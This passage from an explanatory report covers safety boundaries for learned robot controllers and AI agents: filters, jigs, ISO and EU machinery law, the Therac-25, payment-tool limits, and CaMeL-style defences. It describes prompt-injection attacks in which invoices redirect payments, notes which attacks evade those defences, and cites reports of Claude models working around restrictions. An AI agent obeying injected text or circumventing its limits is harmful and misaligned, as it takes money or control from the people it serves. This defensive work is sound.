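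The theorem assumes that the filter never blocks a safe action, but a filter with a margin for sensor errors regularly blocks safe actions. The theorem also applies only if the policy uses the same filter in training and deployment. In tests with a simulated car, one filter allowed an action only if a simulation showed that the car could still stop safely afterwards. With this filter, the car had no violations during training and performed at least as well as cars trained without a filter. Cars with a filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety had violations, but fewer than cars without a filter.

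A policy can keep pushing against the limit even when the filter is reliable. Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports of policies that didn't account for the filter and repeatedly triggered it, which made the robot oscillate. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and choose strategies that avoid needless corrections. *FAITH* (2026) also lets the policy adapt to the filter's corrections during training, with no safety term in the policy's reward.

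In *FAITH*, the filter is also learned, so the learning system shapes its own boundary, as it did in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. But here the filter learns from a separate measure of safety, so moving the boundary to make the task easier doesn't improve the filter's score.

Pressing against a boundary does more damage when the boundary is physical. A software filter can reduce an unsafe command without wearing out, but a drill that presses sideways on its bushing bends the jig and wears it out. A simulator that treats the jig as perfectly rigid would not reproduce either effect, so a policy trained in it could learn to line up the drill by pressing on the bushing. Engineers could discourage this by penalising side force during training, as well as limiting the force itself.

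The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three ways to combine a filter with training. Engineers can add the filter only after training, train with it in place, or train with it and also give the policy information about how the filter responds. The book warns that a policy may never learn to be safe if the filter is added only after training, and may come to rely on the filter if trained with it. The results from Yang and colleagues support training with both a filter and a safety reward, then leaving the filter on. If the filter did not work in one run in a hundred, their policy trained with only the filter would have about six more failures per 1,000 runs, while the policy trained with both would have less than one more.

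### When the fixture moves

A policy can also use a physical fixture as a guide. In *Play2Perfect*, Lum, Kedia and colleagues (2026) trained a five-fingered robot hand to assemble parts. The policy first practised moving simple objects into random positions in simulation, then learned specific tasks such as putting a peg into a block. The block is the fixture, because it determines where the peg ends up.

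Before the second stage of training, the policy moved the peg straight towards its final position. Afterwards, it tilted the peg, touched the block near the hole, made small corrections by touch and pushed once the peg was lined up. On the physical robot, this worked in 90% of attempts with 2 mm of clearance and 60% with 0.5 mm. The policy trained only on simple objects succeeded in 20% of attempts at 2 mm and none at 0.5 mm.

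This strategy depends on the block staying where it is. The fixtures couldn't move in simulation, but on the physical robot the team had taped them to a foam tabletop for safety, so they could shift or give way when the hand pressed on them. Lum and colleagues report that this sometimes made the policy struggle, because its corrections no longer moved the peg relative to the hole as they had in training. They don't say how many of the 18 failures in 60 physical trials had this cause. Losing track of the part and dropping it were also common problems.

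The team then trained policies in simulation with fixtures that were free to move. On the peg task and the first step of a beam assembly, these policies performed close to those trained with fixed fixtures, so a policy can learn to work with a fixture that isn't fastened down, at least for some shapes. Contact displaced the fixtures more easily in the second beam step and when screwing in a table leg.

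A fixture can also make a task so easy that the policy learns a poor technique. In one simulated test, a fixture propped up the peg so the hand could pick it up easily. A policy trained from scratch eventually learned the task, but it balanced the peg on the hand's thumb instead of gripping it. Its success rate fell to about 20% under a 10-newton push on the peg, and to zero under stronger pushes. A policy that had first practised with many objects stayed above 75% even under the strongest push. Both policies had the same fixture, so the difference came from the second policy's earlier practice.

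For a drill jig, training with a movable plate would not prevent misplaced holes, because a policy that learned to find the bushing after knocking the plate sideways would still drill in the wrong place. It would be better to clamp the plate firmly and stop the robot if a sensor detects that the plate has moved.

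## How safety standards and law treat learned control

A sensor that stops the robot when a jig plate moves protects the holes. It also performs a safety function if its failure could put someone's hand at risk. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Standards and law place their strictest demands on safety functions and make fewer demands on how a robot chooses its movements. A factory can therefore use a learned policy without proving it safe, as long as no protection for people depends on it.

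### Design first, then guards, then warnings

ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery, ranks protective measures. Designers should first remove the hazard, or reduce the risk, by changing the machine itself. They should then guard people against the hazards that remain, and finally warn users about any risk the guards leave. The Machinery Regulation makes this order compulsory, so a manufacturer can't substitute a warning sign for a guard that would fit.

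| Measure | Usual place in the order | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Motor too weak to injure anyone | Design | The right choice of motor and tool |
| Hard stop on a joint | Design, or a guard added later | Its strength and position |
| Fence | Guard | Its height, strength and distance from the arm |
| Interlocked gate | Guard | The switch, the wiring and how fast the arm stops |
| Safety-rated software limit | Guard | Sensors, processors and brakes |
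| Sign or training | Warning | People noticing and remembering it |

A drill jig is usually there to improve the part rather than to protect the worker, so it may not belong in this order. It counts as a design measure if it removes a reason to go near the drill, for example by holding a panel that a worker used to hold by hand. But if someone has to reach in to load each panel, the jig adds a risk that needs its own guard.

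The regulation treats emergency stop buttons only as a backup to other measures, so a supervisor who watches a learned policy with one hand on the button is not enough. If the supervisor takes half a second to react and the arm moves at 2 m/s, the arm travels a metre before it begins to brake.

There is some disagreement about the second step. At the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France noted that a draft revision of ISO 12100 would allow alternatives to fixed or interlocked guards where these are impractical. This appears to conflict with the regulation, which requires physical barriers in some cases. Some participants argued that physical guards should not be the only acceptable solution, and the group broadly agreed that the draft needed work.

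### Limiting the space a robot can reach

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, defines the maximum space as everything that the arm, its tool and the part it holds can reach. Limiting devices reduce this to the restricted space, and the robot normally uses only part of that, called the operating space. A learned policy has no programmed positions that would show its operating space in advance, so the engineer should assume that the arm may go anywhere in the restricted space.

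Suppose an arm reaches 1.3 m and carries a 0.2 m tool, which holds a part that sticks out another 0.5 m. The maximum space then extends 2 m from the base. Two hard stops, which are solid blocks that a joint runs into, can limit the base joint to half a turn and keep the arm away from a walkway behind the robot. If the arm can also lean back over the base, the shoulder joint needs a stop as well.

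A hard stop has to withstand a fully loaded arm at full speed. It works without power or software, but it limits only the angle of one joint, so it can't mark out a box around a workbench. Safety-rated software can restrict a joint's angle with an axis limit, or keep the arm inside or outside a region with a space limit. In a typical design, two processors read the joint positions separately, and either one can stop the arm if the arm crosses a limit or the two readings disagree. Unlike these limits, most of the virtual fixtures described earlier have no safety certification.

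A space limit applies only to the shape the engineer entered. If the engineer enters the tool's shape but forgets the 0.5 m part, the part can cross the boundary while the safety system still registers the arm as inside it.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which replaced the 2011 edition, specifies more precisely which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable each must be. It also incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, including limits on contact force, and applies the word "collaborative" to the whole application instead of the arm. This makes sense because an arm that limits its contact force can still injure someone if it is holding a knife. The new edition adds a separate class for small, slow robots and cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety.

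The European version became a harmonised standard in September 2026. Authorities presume that a product that follows a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (Zoder, 2026, *Die neue Maschinen-Verordnung EU 2023/1230*). But the European Commission told its expert group in April 2026 that it would restrict this presumption for existing standards where they don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI safety.

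### What a performance level measures

ISO 13849 rates how reliably a control system carries out a safety function, on five performance levels from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of hourly rates for dangerous failures, which leave the function unable to act when needed. The rate is below one in a million per hour at level d, which the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 generally required for robots, and below one in ten million at level e.

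A robot running nonstop operates for 8,760 hours a year. At the upper limit of level d, its safety function would fail dangerously about once in 114 years. In a fleet of 1,000 robots, this would happen almost nine times a year, although a failure injures someone only if a person is in danger before anyone notices the failure.

Engineers can reach such low rates by using two channels that check each other. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and a daily test finds any failure. Both channels are then so unlikely to fail independently on the same day that shared causes, such as a power surge, matter much more. If 2% of failures affect both channels, the combined rate is about two in ten million per hour, which is within level d.

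Two copies of a learned model wouldn't give the same benefit, because both would make the same mistake on the same image. Two models with different training might still fail on the same images. Testing alone is slow. By the 3/N rule, engineers would need to run 1,000 robots for about four months without a failure to show that they fail less than once per million hours.

These failure rates describe hardware. Ordinary software doesn't wear out, so ISO 13849 relies on careful specification, review and testing to keep mistakes out of it. Reviewers can't check a policy's billions of parameters this way. DGUV Forum, a magazine from Germany's statutory accident insurers, says that certifying AI for machine protection is complex and needs new methods. It adds that assistance systems can already use AI without a rigorous safety proof. For example, a learned camera system can be useful for warning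 workers who come too close, if a conventional guard still protects them.

A performance level also doesn't show that the engineers chose the right safety function. A level e switch on the front gate doesn't protect someone who enters through an unguarded gap at the back.

### A learned policy inside a fenced cell

Suppose a vision-language-action model drills panels in a cell with a fence, one gate and safety-rated limits. The model runs on its own computer and sends target positions to the robot's controller. A separate safety controller reads the joint positions, the gate switch and the stop buttons, and can cut power to the motors. The model cannot send input to the safety controller or change its settings.

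The engineer then assesses the cell as if the arm could make any movement within its limits at any time. The fence has to be strong enough and far enough away for the arm's highest speed and heaviest load. If the arm needs 0.6 seconds to stop, someone who opens the gate and walks in at 1.6 m/s covers almost a metre in that time. If a person could reach the danger before it has passed, the European Union requires a lock that keeps the gate closed until then.

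The policy also controls the gripper, so it might let go of a part mid-swing. A 2 kg part released at 3 m/s carries 9 joules, and the fence has to be able to stop it even if the policy has never thrown anything.

With these measures in place, the engineer can protect people outside the fence without predicting the policy's movements. This applies the four premises of the general argument to one kind of harm. The policy can still ruin a panel. The fence also doesn't protect someone who is still inside when a colleague closes the gate, so the cell needs a way to prevent the arm from restarting until a person has checked that the cell is empty.

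Maintenance and training need different rules because people may have to work near the arm with the gate open. The regulation allows this only in a special mode that disables automatic operation. In that mode, the arm can make dangerous movements only under conditions that reduce the risk, and only while someone holds down a control. A policy that restarts the arm because its camera detects a new panel would break this rule.

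The arrangement becomes much harder to approve if the factory removes the fence and relies on a learned vision system to spot people, because that system then performs a safety function. The same applies to the learned parts of the filters described earlier if a factory uses them to protect people as well as milk cartons.

### The Therac-25

The best-known case of software replacing hardware protection is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the case in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

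The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. It made X-rays by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The strong beam could hit the patient almost directly if it came on while the turntable was in the wrong position.

The earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software, some of it reused from older machines.

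In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and one part of the program missed any change made during that time. The screen showed the correct treatment, but the machine's settings didn't match. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, concentrated on a small area. A second patient in Tyler received an overdose in the same way three weeks later.

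After hearing about these accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20. Students there often made mistakes when entering treatments, and the machine's fuses and breakers blew more often whenever a new class started. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so the fault had seemed only a nuisance.

This is good evidence that an independent boundary can prevent harm from a cause its designers never foresaw. It also shows how a boundary can hide a fault. The Therac-20's safety record reflected the software and the interlocks together, so it was little evidence about the software alone. The same was true of the simulated robot that Yang and colleagues trained with only a filter. Engineers who run a learned policy in a fenced cell should therefore record every time the arm reaches a safety limit, and investigate if this happens more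 often after an update.

The comparison is limited because people wrote the Therac-25's software by hand. Once investigators knew the keystroke sequence, they could reproduce the fault and find its cause in the code. A learned policy's mistake may have no single cause that an engineer can remove. The case therefore doesn't show how often learned controllers fail or whether they fail in similar ways.

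The missing hardware wasn't the only problem. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure. After a 1985 accident in Ontario, the company blamed a switch, although it couldn't reproduce the failure, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming accidents like these on a single software error. A company that responds to accident reports this way could also ignore warnings from a good interlock.

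### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. Manufacturers can still assess many machines themselves, but six categories need assessment by an independent organisation, called a notified body, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023). Four are conventional equipment, such as vehicle lifts. The fifth is safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and the sixth is machinery with such systems built in. For the sixth, the notified body examines only the learned system.

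Both categories cover only learned systems that ensure a safety function. A learned person detector that stops the arm could therefore need assessment by a notified body, while a policy that only drills panels inside a fence would not.

Annex III of the regulation, which lists the essential safety requirements, goes further. Section 1.2.1 covers the control systems of machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy, whether or not they perform a safety function. These systems must not cause the machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The English wording could mean one limit or two, but the German version, which Zoder quotes, refers separately to the machine's defined task and its defined range of movement.

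Hard stops can limit an arm's range of movement but can't restrict it to its task, so a boundary in space meets only half of this requirement.

The task is also harder to define for a robot that takes verbal instructions. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that the user often chooses the robot's tasks and working area and may change them frequently. A new arm or a software update can change them too. Mahler expects future standards to work out the details. A manufacturer could define the task as a fixed list of operations and have a separate program reject anything else, but "tidy the workshop" would be very hard to define this way.

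Several other rules in section 1.2.1 resemble the conditions for a reliable fixture. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. This is similar to keeping a policy away from the clamps on its jig. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to keep data on their safety software's decisions for a year, and people must be able to correct the machines at any time.

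European Union law also covers changes made to a machine after delivery. A "substantial modification" is a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain new protective measures necessary. Anyone who makes such a change professionally takes on the manufacturer's duties. Retraining a policy in a well-designed cell probably wouldn't count, because the fence and limits are already designed for every movement the arm can make. It might count for a robot whose safety depends on gentle movements, if the new policy makes the robot move less gently and a fence becomes necessary.

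### Whether a frozen policy is "self-evolving"

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Some systems keep learning during use, but many manufacturers freeze a policy's parameters before delivery, and it isn't clear whether the stricter rules apply to these frozen systems. Many experts want this clarified, according to *KI rechtssicher in die Praxis bringen* (2026), a press release from Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute that helped 15 companies prepare for the new rules.

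Zoder, a consultant who represented Austria in drafting the 2006 directive, argues that fully trained AI falls outside the two categories that need a notified body, and cites recital 55 of the regulation. Intertek (2025) disagrees, arguing that a frozen model still acquired its behaviour by adapting to data and can be just as hard to predict. Intertek sells testing services, so a broad reading would benefit its business.

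The wording of Annex III gives Zoder some support. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards during a machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, which suggests change after delivery. DGUV Test, the accident insurers' testing organisation, makes a similar technical distinction between systems that stop learning and those that continue, and advises that systems that continue learning must not dangerously affect safety functions.

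The narrow reading seems closer to the word "evolving", but Intertek's argument for the broad reading seems to fit the purpose of the rules better. Mahler notes that recital 54 justifies the rules by AI's dependence on data, its opacity, its autonomy and its connectivity, all of which can apply to a frozen model.

The two readings may differ little in practice. Devices that detect people are also on a second list, whatever technology they use. The European Commission confirmed in April 2026 that manufacturers of devices on this list must use a notified body unless they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Until a suitable standard exists for learned person detectors, a manufacturer will probably need a notified body under either reading.

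For a policy that only moves the arm, the dispute affects whether the rule on task and movement space applies. Even if that rule doesn't apply, section 1.2.1 requires that errors in any machine's control logic not lead to hazardous situations, so the fence and limits are necessary either way.

Official guidance may help, though it won't be binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission released four chapters of its own guide in autumn 2026, including one on cybersecurity. In October, about three months before the regulation applies, the drafting group still hadn't fully agreed on the text about AI in safety functions.

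### The Digital Omnibus

Until 27 July 2026, a learned safety component in a machine could fall under both the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. The AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in certain products that need a third-party assessment. On that date, Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's first annex, so most of the high-risk duties no longer apply directly to machinery.

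The Commission must instead add the relevant AI Act duties to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These duties cover, for example, risk management, training data, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. Until standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

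Machine builders had asked for relief from overlapping rules. PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* quotes Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German machine builders' association, who warned of "burdensome double regulation" that would slow the use of AI in industry. Mahler had found examples of overlap. Both laws required human oversight and record-keeping, but the Machinery Regulation required manufacturers to keep data on safety decisions for one year, whereas the AI Act required event logs to be kept for at least six months. A manufacturer could probably have met both requirements by keeping everything for a year, but would still have had to work out what each law meant.

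The industry's support was conditional. During the negotiations, VDMA complained that lawmakers had added complicated provisions to the plan. It recommended keeping the original rules unless lawmakers could agree on a real simplification, because a halfway solution might create even more confusion.

The worker-safety case against the change is that it replaces duties already in law with ones the Commission has yet to write. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties, not abolish them, but that the effect will depend on the delegated acts. For example, a person detector trained mostly on images of standing adults might miss a kneeling worker. The AI Act has specific rules on whether training data represent the people a system will encounter, while the Machinery Regulation requires the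 detector to be safe but has no equivalent rule on training data yet.

The delay alone is weaker evidence against the move, because the same law also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties for other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so machinery would probably have had to wait anyway. The bigger risk is that the delegated acts arrive late or that the Parliament or the Council rejects them, and the AI Act's duties would not automatically apply to machinery in the meantime.

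The third-party assessment of learned safety components still begins in January 2027. Zoder reported in June 2026 on efforts to postpone it by at least two years, but the Omnibus contains no such delay. The Omnibus changes very little for a learned policy that works behind a fence and performs no safety function, since such a policy would not normally have been high-risk under the AI Act. It matters much more to a factory that wants to replace the fence with a learned system that keeps the arm away from people.

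## What carries over to AI agents that act through software

Many AI agents are language models that act by calling tools, which are programs that send an email, edit a file or pay a bill when the model outputs a request in the right format. A developer can put a check between the model and the tool that always refuses certain requests. This check works much like a drill plate, and people who work on AI safety would like it to be as dependable. A steel fixture is dependable because it constrains every controller, needs no judgement during the work and is easy to inspect. The controller also can't alter it, and what it blocks closely matches what would cause harm. Software checks have these properties to different degrees.

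### A payment tool with fixed limits

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its invoices. The agent reads each invoice and requests a payment through a tool, which accepts only payees on a list of 40 suppliers, at most $500 per payment and at most 20 payments a day. The most that can leave the account through this tool in a day is

20 × $500 = $10,000.

The tool keeps a count, n, of the payments it has made that day. It makes a payment only if the payee is on the list, the amount is at most $500 and n is below 20, and then it adds 1 to n. Since n starts each day at 0 and no request can raise it above 20, the set of states with n ≤ 20 is forward invariant. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds even if the model is confused or a fraudster has taken it over.

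As with the drill plate, the conclusion holds only if the agent has no other route to the money, such as the company's online banking, a saved card number or a colleague who makes transfers whenever the agent emails a request. The agent must also be unable to edit the list, the limits or the count.

How the tool counts payments also matters. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can make 20 payments just before midnight and 20 just after, so $20,000 leaves within minutes. A limit on every 24-hour period prevents this. If two requests arrive together when n = 19, both may go through unless the tool handles them one at a time. If the company runs ten copies of the agent and each has its own count, the daily limit becomes $100,000. The company should therefore attach the count to the bank account, for the same reason a drill jig works best when attached to the panel.

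Even with a flawless version of the tool, the agent can make expensive mistakes. It can pay $480 to the wrong listed supplier, pay the same invoice twice or split a $3,000 bill into six payments that each pass the check. It can also fail to pay anyone, because the tool, like a jig, provides safety but not liveness.

A tighter check could prevent most of these errors. The tool could require every payment to match the payee and amount of an open purchase order, and close the order afterwards. The agent could then pay the wrong supplier only if the order was wrong. But the orders would have to come from people or from a system that the agent can't write to. If the orders were that complete, a short conventional program could probably pay the bills instead.

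| Property of a steel fixture | Does it carry over? | What it depends on in software |
|---|---|---|
| Binds every controller | Fully | Every relevant action goes through the check |
| Needs no judgement at run time | Partly | The rule concerns form, amounts or sources, not meaning |
| Is easy to inspect | Partly | The check is short and the software beneath it is sound |
| Stays out of the controller's reach | Partly, and less so as agents improve | No unknown route leads around the check |
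| Matches the shape of the harm | Partly for narrow tasks, not at all for many open-ended ones | Someone can define the harm exactly |

### Binding every controller

Unlike a bushing, the payment tool's limit has no clearance and doesn't bend under load, so a model can't get a $501 payment through by repeating the request or wording it more persuasively. Too many requests might crash the tool, so it should pay nothing when it fails.

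A good way to test this property is to remove the model's choices from the experiment. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by inserting harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker already controlled the model. The test covered 609 task-attack pairs and used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, but the choice of model hardly matters because the outcome depends mainly on enforcement outside the model. Some attacks failed even without a defence, for example because the agent hadn't yet loaded the data that the attack needed. A low attack success rate is therefore good evidence for a defence only if the rate without the defence is much higher.

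### Output restricted to a grammar

A rule that a program can apply mechanically needs no judgement at run time. Constrained decoding is a widely used example. It restricts a model's output to a formal grammar, which is a set of rules that defines which strings of symbols are valid. The grammar for a payment request might allow only the name of a listed payee followed by a whole number from 1 to 500.

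A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If x is the text so far and t is a possible next token, the new probability is

p′(t | x) = p(t | x) / Z if some valid string begins with x followed by t, and 0 otherwise,

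where Z is the total probability of the tokens that remain. After the digits 51, for instance, the program blocks any further digit, because even 510 is over the limit. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (2025) explains that this check runs in step with the model, so the model avoids invalid text without having to start again.

The output then has the right form but may still be false. "Baker Ltd, 480" is a valid request whether the company owes Baker $480 or nothing. *AGDecode* (2026) notes that grammar rules alone don't cover requirements involving context or meaning, and that methods that cover some of them are much more complex and slower. A grammar that allows only payments also forces the model to pay someone even when it finds no genuine invoice, so the grammar should include a way to decline.

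Constrained decoding can also jam. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stay Within Your Bounds* that many practical decoders check only whether the text so far could still become valid. Suppose a model can output at most 100 tokens, and every opening bracket needs a closing one. After 60 opening brackets the text still passes this check, but the 40 remaining tokens can't close them all. Collura and colleagues estimate in advance how far each partial text is from a complete one, and use the estimates to steer the model away from dead ends. Every output of their decoder fits the grammar.

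A company could have a second model check whether an invoice is genuine. That check needs judgement, and it can fail on unfamiliar documents just as a robot's learned safety filter can fail on unfamiliar objects.

### CaMeL

Agents that read documents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the agent follows instructions in text that it should only read. An invoice might contain an instruction to pay someone else, for example. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which uses ordinary code to limit what untrusted text can influence and doesn't try to recognise injected instructions.

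*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as having two language models and an interpreter, a program that runs code. The privileged model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads the untrusted data but has no tools, so it can only return values such as a name or an amount. The interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a short function called a policy checks these labels and allows or blocks the call.

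Suppose a user writes "Pay Baker's latest invoice". The privileged model writes a plan to find the invoice, get the amount from the quarantined model and pay Baker that amount. A malicious line in the invoice can change the amount, but it can't add a second payment, because the plan was finished before anything read the invoice.

A policy can protect the amount as well. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for payments that, in simplified notation, is

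always: call send_money ⇒ not (recipient tainted or amount tainted),

where "tainted" means that the value comes from a source the system doesn't trust. This rule stops a payment based on the altered invoice. It also stops a payment based on a genuine one, because that amount comes from an untrusted document too.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and a set of prompt injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks in the original evaluation while keeping task performance comparable. Later tests also found very few successful attacks, but the loss in task performance appeared much larger. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two different models, and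 *SecureClaw* (2026) reports testing an adapted version in all four areas. Nikolaou and colleagues ran all 97 tasks without any attacks.

| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 5 of 622 | 66 of 96 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 0 of 588 | 36 of 96 |
| *SecureClaw*, all areas | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
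| Nikolaou and colleagues, all areas | Not tested | 49 of 97 |

In the banking runs, the fixed plan alone stopped more than 99% of the attacks. Switching on the policies stopped the rest, but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 69% to 38%. Whether the policies are worth using depends on how much damage one successful attack can do.

The attack figures slightly overstate how well the design resists attacks. About two-thirds of the banking attacks needed a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so they had almost no chance of succeeding. The other 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack were harder to block. Garby and colleagues calculate that a design could block all 47 even if its true resistance rate were about 92%. An attacker who knew the design would concentrate on cases like these.

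In the run by Nikolaou and colleagues, CaMeL failed to complete 48 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. In 22 of these, the plan ran but didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. Policies blocked most of the other 26. A stronger model would help less with the blocked tasks, because many require an action that the rules forbid.

Planning without seeing the data itself lowers performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a benchmark in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Even without any policies, CaMeL reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing it, and more capable models seem to be better at this.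 As with robot policies and their filters, some of the lost performance comes from a controller that hasn't yet adapted to its boundary.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that agents that are secure individually may not be secure together. One CaMeL agent can treat a piece of text as data and pass it to another agent, which receives it as part of its instructions. The two robot arms facing each other across a bench had a similar problem. For the CaMeL agents, the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels and had the interpreter enforce the separation. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels.

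One kind of attack remains very difficult for any system of this type to stop. A user may ask an agent to make whatever payment a file requests, and an attacker may have replaced the file's contents. The genuine request and the false one would both come from that file, so a rule about sources can't distinguish them. Blocking all payments based on files would stop the attack but also make the user's task impossible. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of the whole approach, and the same case came up in the original CaMeL evaluation.

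### Inspecting a software boundary

The payment tool's check consists of three comparisons and a counter. A reviewer can read it in a few minutes, and unlike a bushing it doesn't wear. But one wrong character in a program can remove a limit entirely, whereas a bushing that is 0.001 mm too wide guides a drill almost as well as a perfect one. The check also relies on an operating system, a database and a network, which together contain far more code than the reviewer could read.

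CaMeL's interpreter is more complicated than the payment check, and Garby and colleagues found cases in which it failed to track where information had come from. They built an alternative called LLMbda, whose interpreter comes with computer-checked proofs that cover every program a model might write in the system's language. If the developers label all sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool, even a model under an attacker's complete control can do only what the trusted tools permit.

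That guarantee is weaker if the model's plan can mark certain untrusted data as acceptable, which some legitimate tasks require. With this option, an agent built in LLMbda completed 36 of 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2, about twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that were attacked. In both, the attacker had replaced a file containing payment instructions.

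A plan written in advance also gives people something to inspect before the agent acts. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, turns each plan into a diagram of possible states and checks every path through it before any tool runs. It can require, for instance, that an agent that opens a security incident ticket later resolves the incident or passes it to a specialist. No jig can enforce a requirement like this. In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though the team had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express.

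For the payment agent, a checker of this kind could reject any plan that never pays the invoice, but it can't guarantee that the bank's server will respond when the plan runs.

### What the agent knows

A bushing resists a drill equally well whether or not the controller knows how the jig works. But many software boundaries depend on what the agent knows. A password stops only agents that don't have it, and a program with a flaw stops only agents that can't find the flaw.

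This is the main weakness of the comparison between steel and software. The assumption that an agent has no other route to the money may be false from the start, but this has no consequences until an agent finds one. An engineer who tested the boundary with last year's model could therefore see no violations for months and then see one soon after an upgrade. With a robot, the engineer can at least limit the search for other routes to those within the arm's reach and strength, which don't change when the policy improves. An agent with internet access has no comparable limit. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions, with minimal real-world impact in the cases identified so far.

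Engineers can make a boundary depend less on the agent's ignorance of how it works. The payment check could run on a separate machine that holds the only credentials for the bank account, and the agent's machine could connect only to the payment tool. The agent could then read every line of the check without being able to change it. AECL did nearly the opposite with the Therac-25, relying on the same software to run the machine and to protect patients.

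Isolation makes the agent less useful, though. An agent that can reach only the payment tool can't look up a supplier's new address or ask a colleague about a suspicious invoice. Each connection the company adds for these tasks is another possible route to harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can access. If the sandbox permits email, sensitive data can still leave in a message that looks ordinary. CaMeL can block some of these messages because it checks where the data in each one came from, but the company must first decide which data may go to whom.

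### Guaranteed safe AI

The payment tool protects one bank account. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a similar kind of argument for AI systems in general. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows, by a proof or a bound on probability, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

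The payment tool is a small example. Its world model is that money leaves the account only through the tool, and that each payment removes exactly the amount requested. The specification is that no more than $10,000 leaves in a day, and the verifier checks the short proof about the count. If the company has forgotten about a saved card number, the world model is wrong even though the proof is still correct.

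Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify enough confidence in dangerous systems, because the situations in use may differ from those in the tests, and a system might detect a test and behave differently. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers understood the theory better. This supports their case for theory, although the load on a bridge is much easier to describe than the effects of advice on a person.

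### Whether anyone can specify harm

The specification is probably the hardest part. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. To prove that it never does, engineers would need a formal definition of harm and a detailed model of what happens when people follow the advice. People also disagree about borderline cases, so there may be no single definition to formalise.

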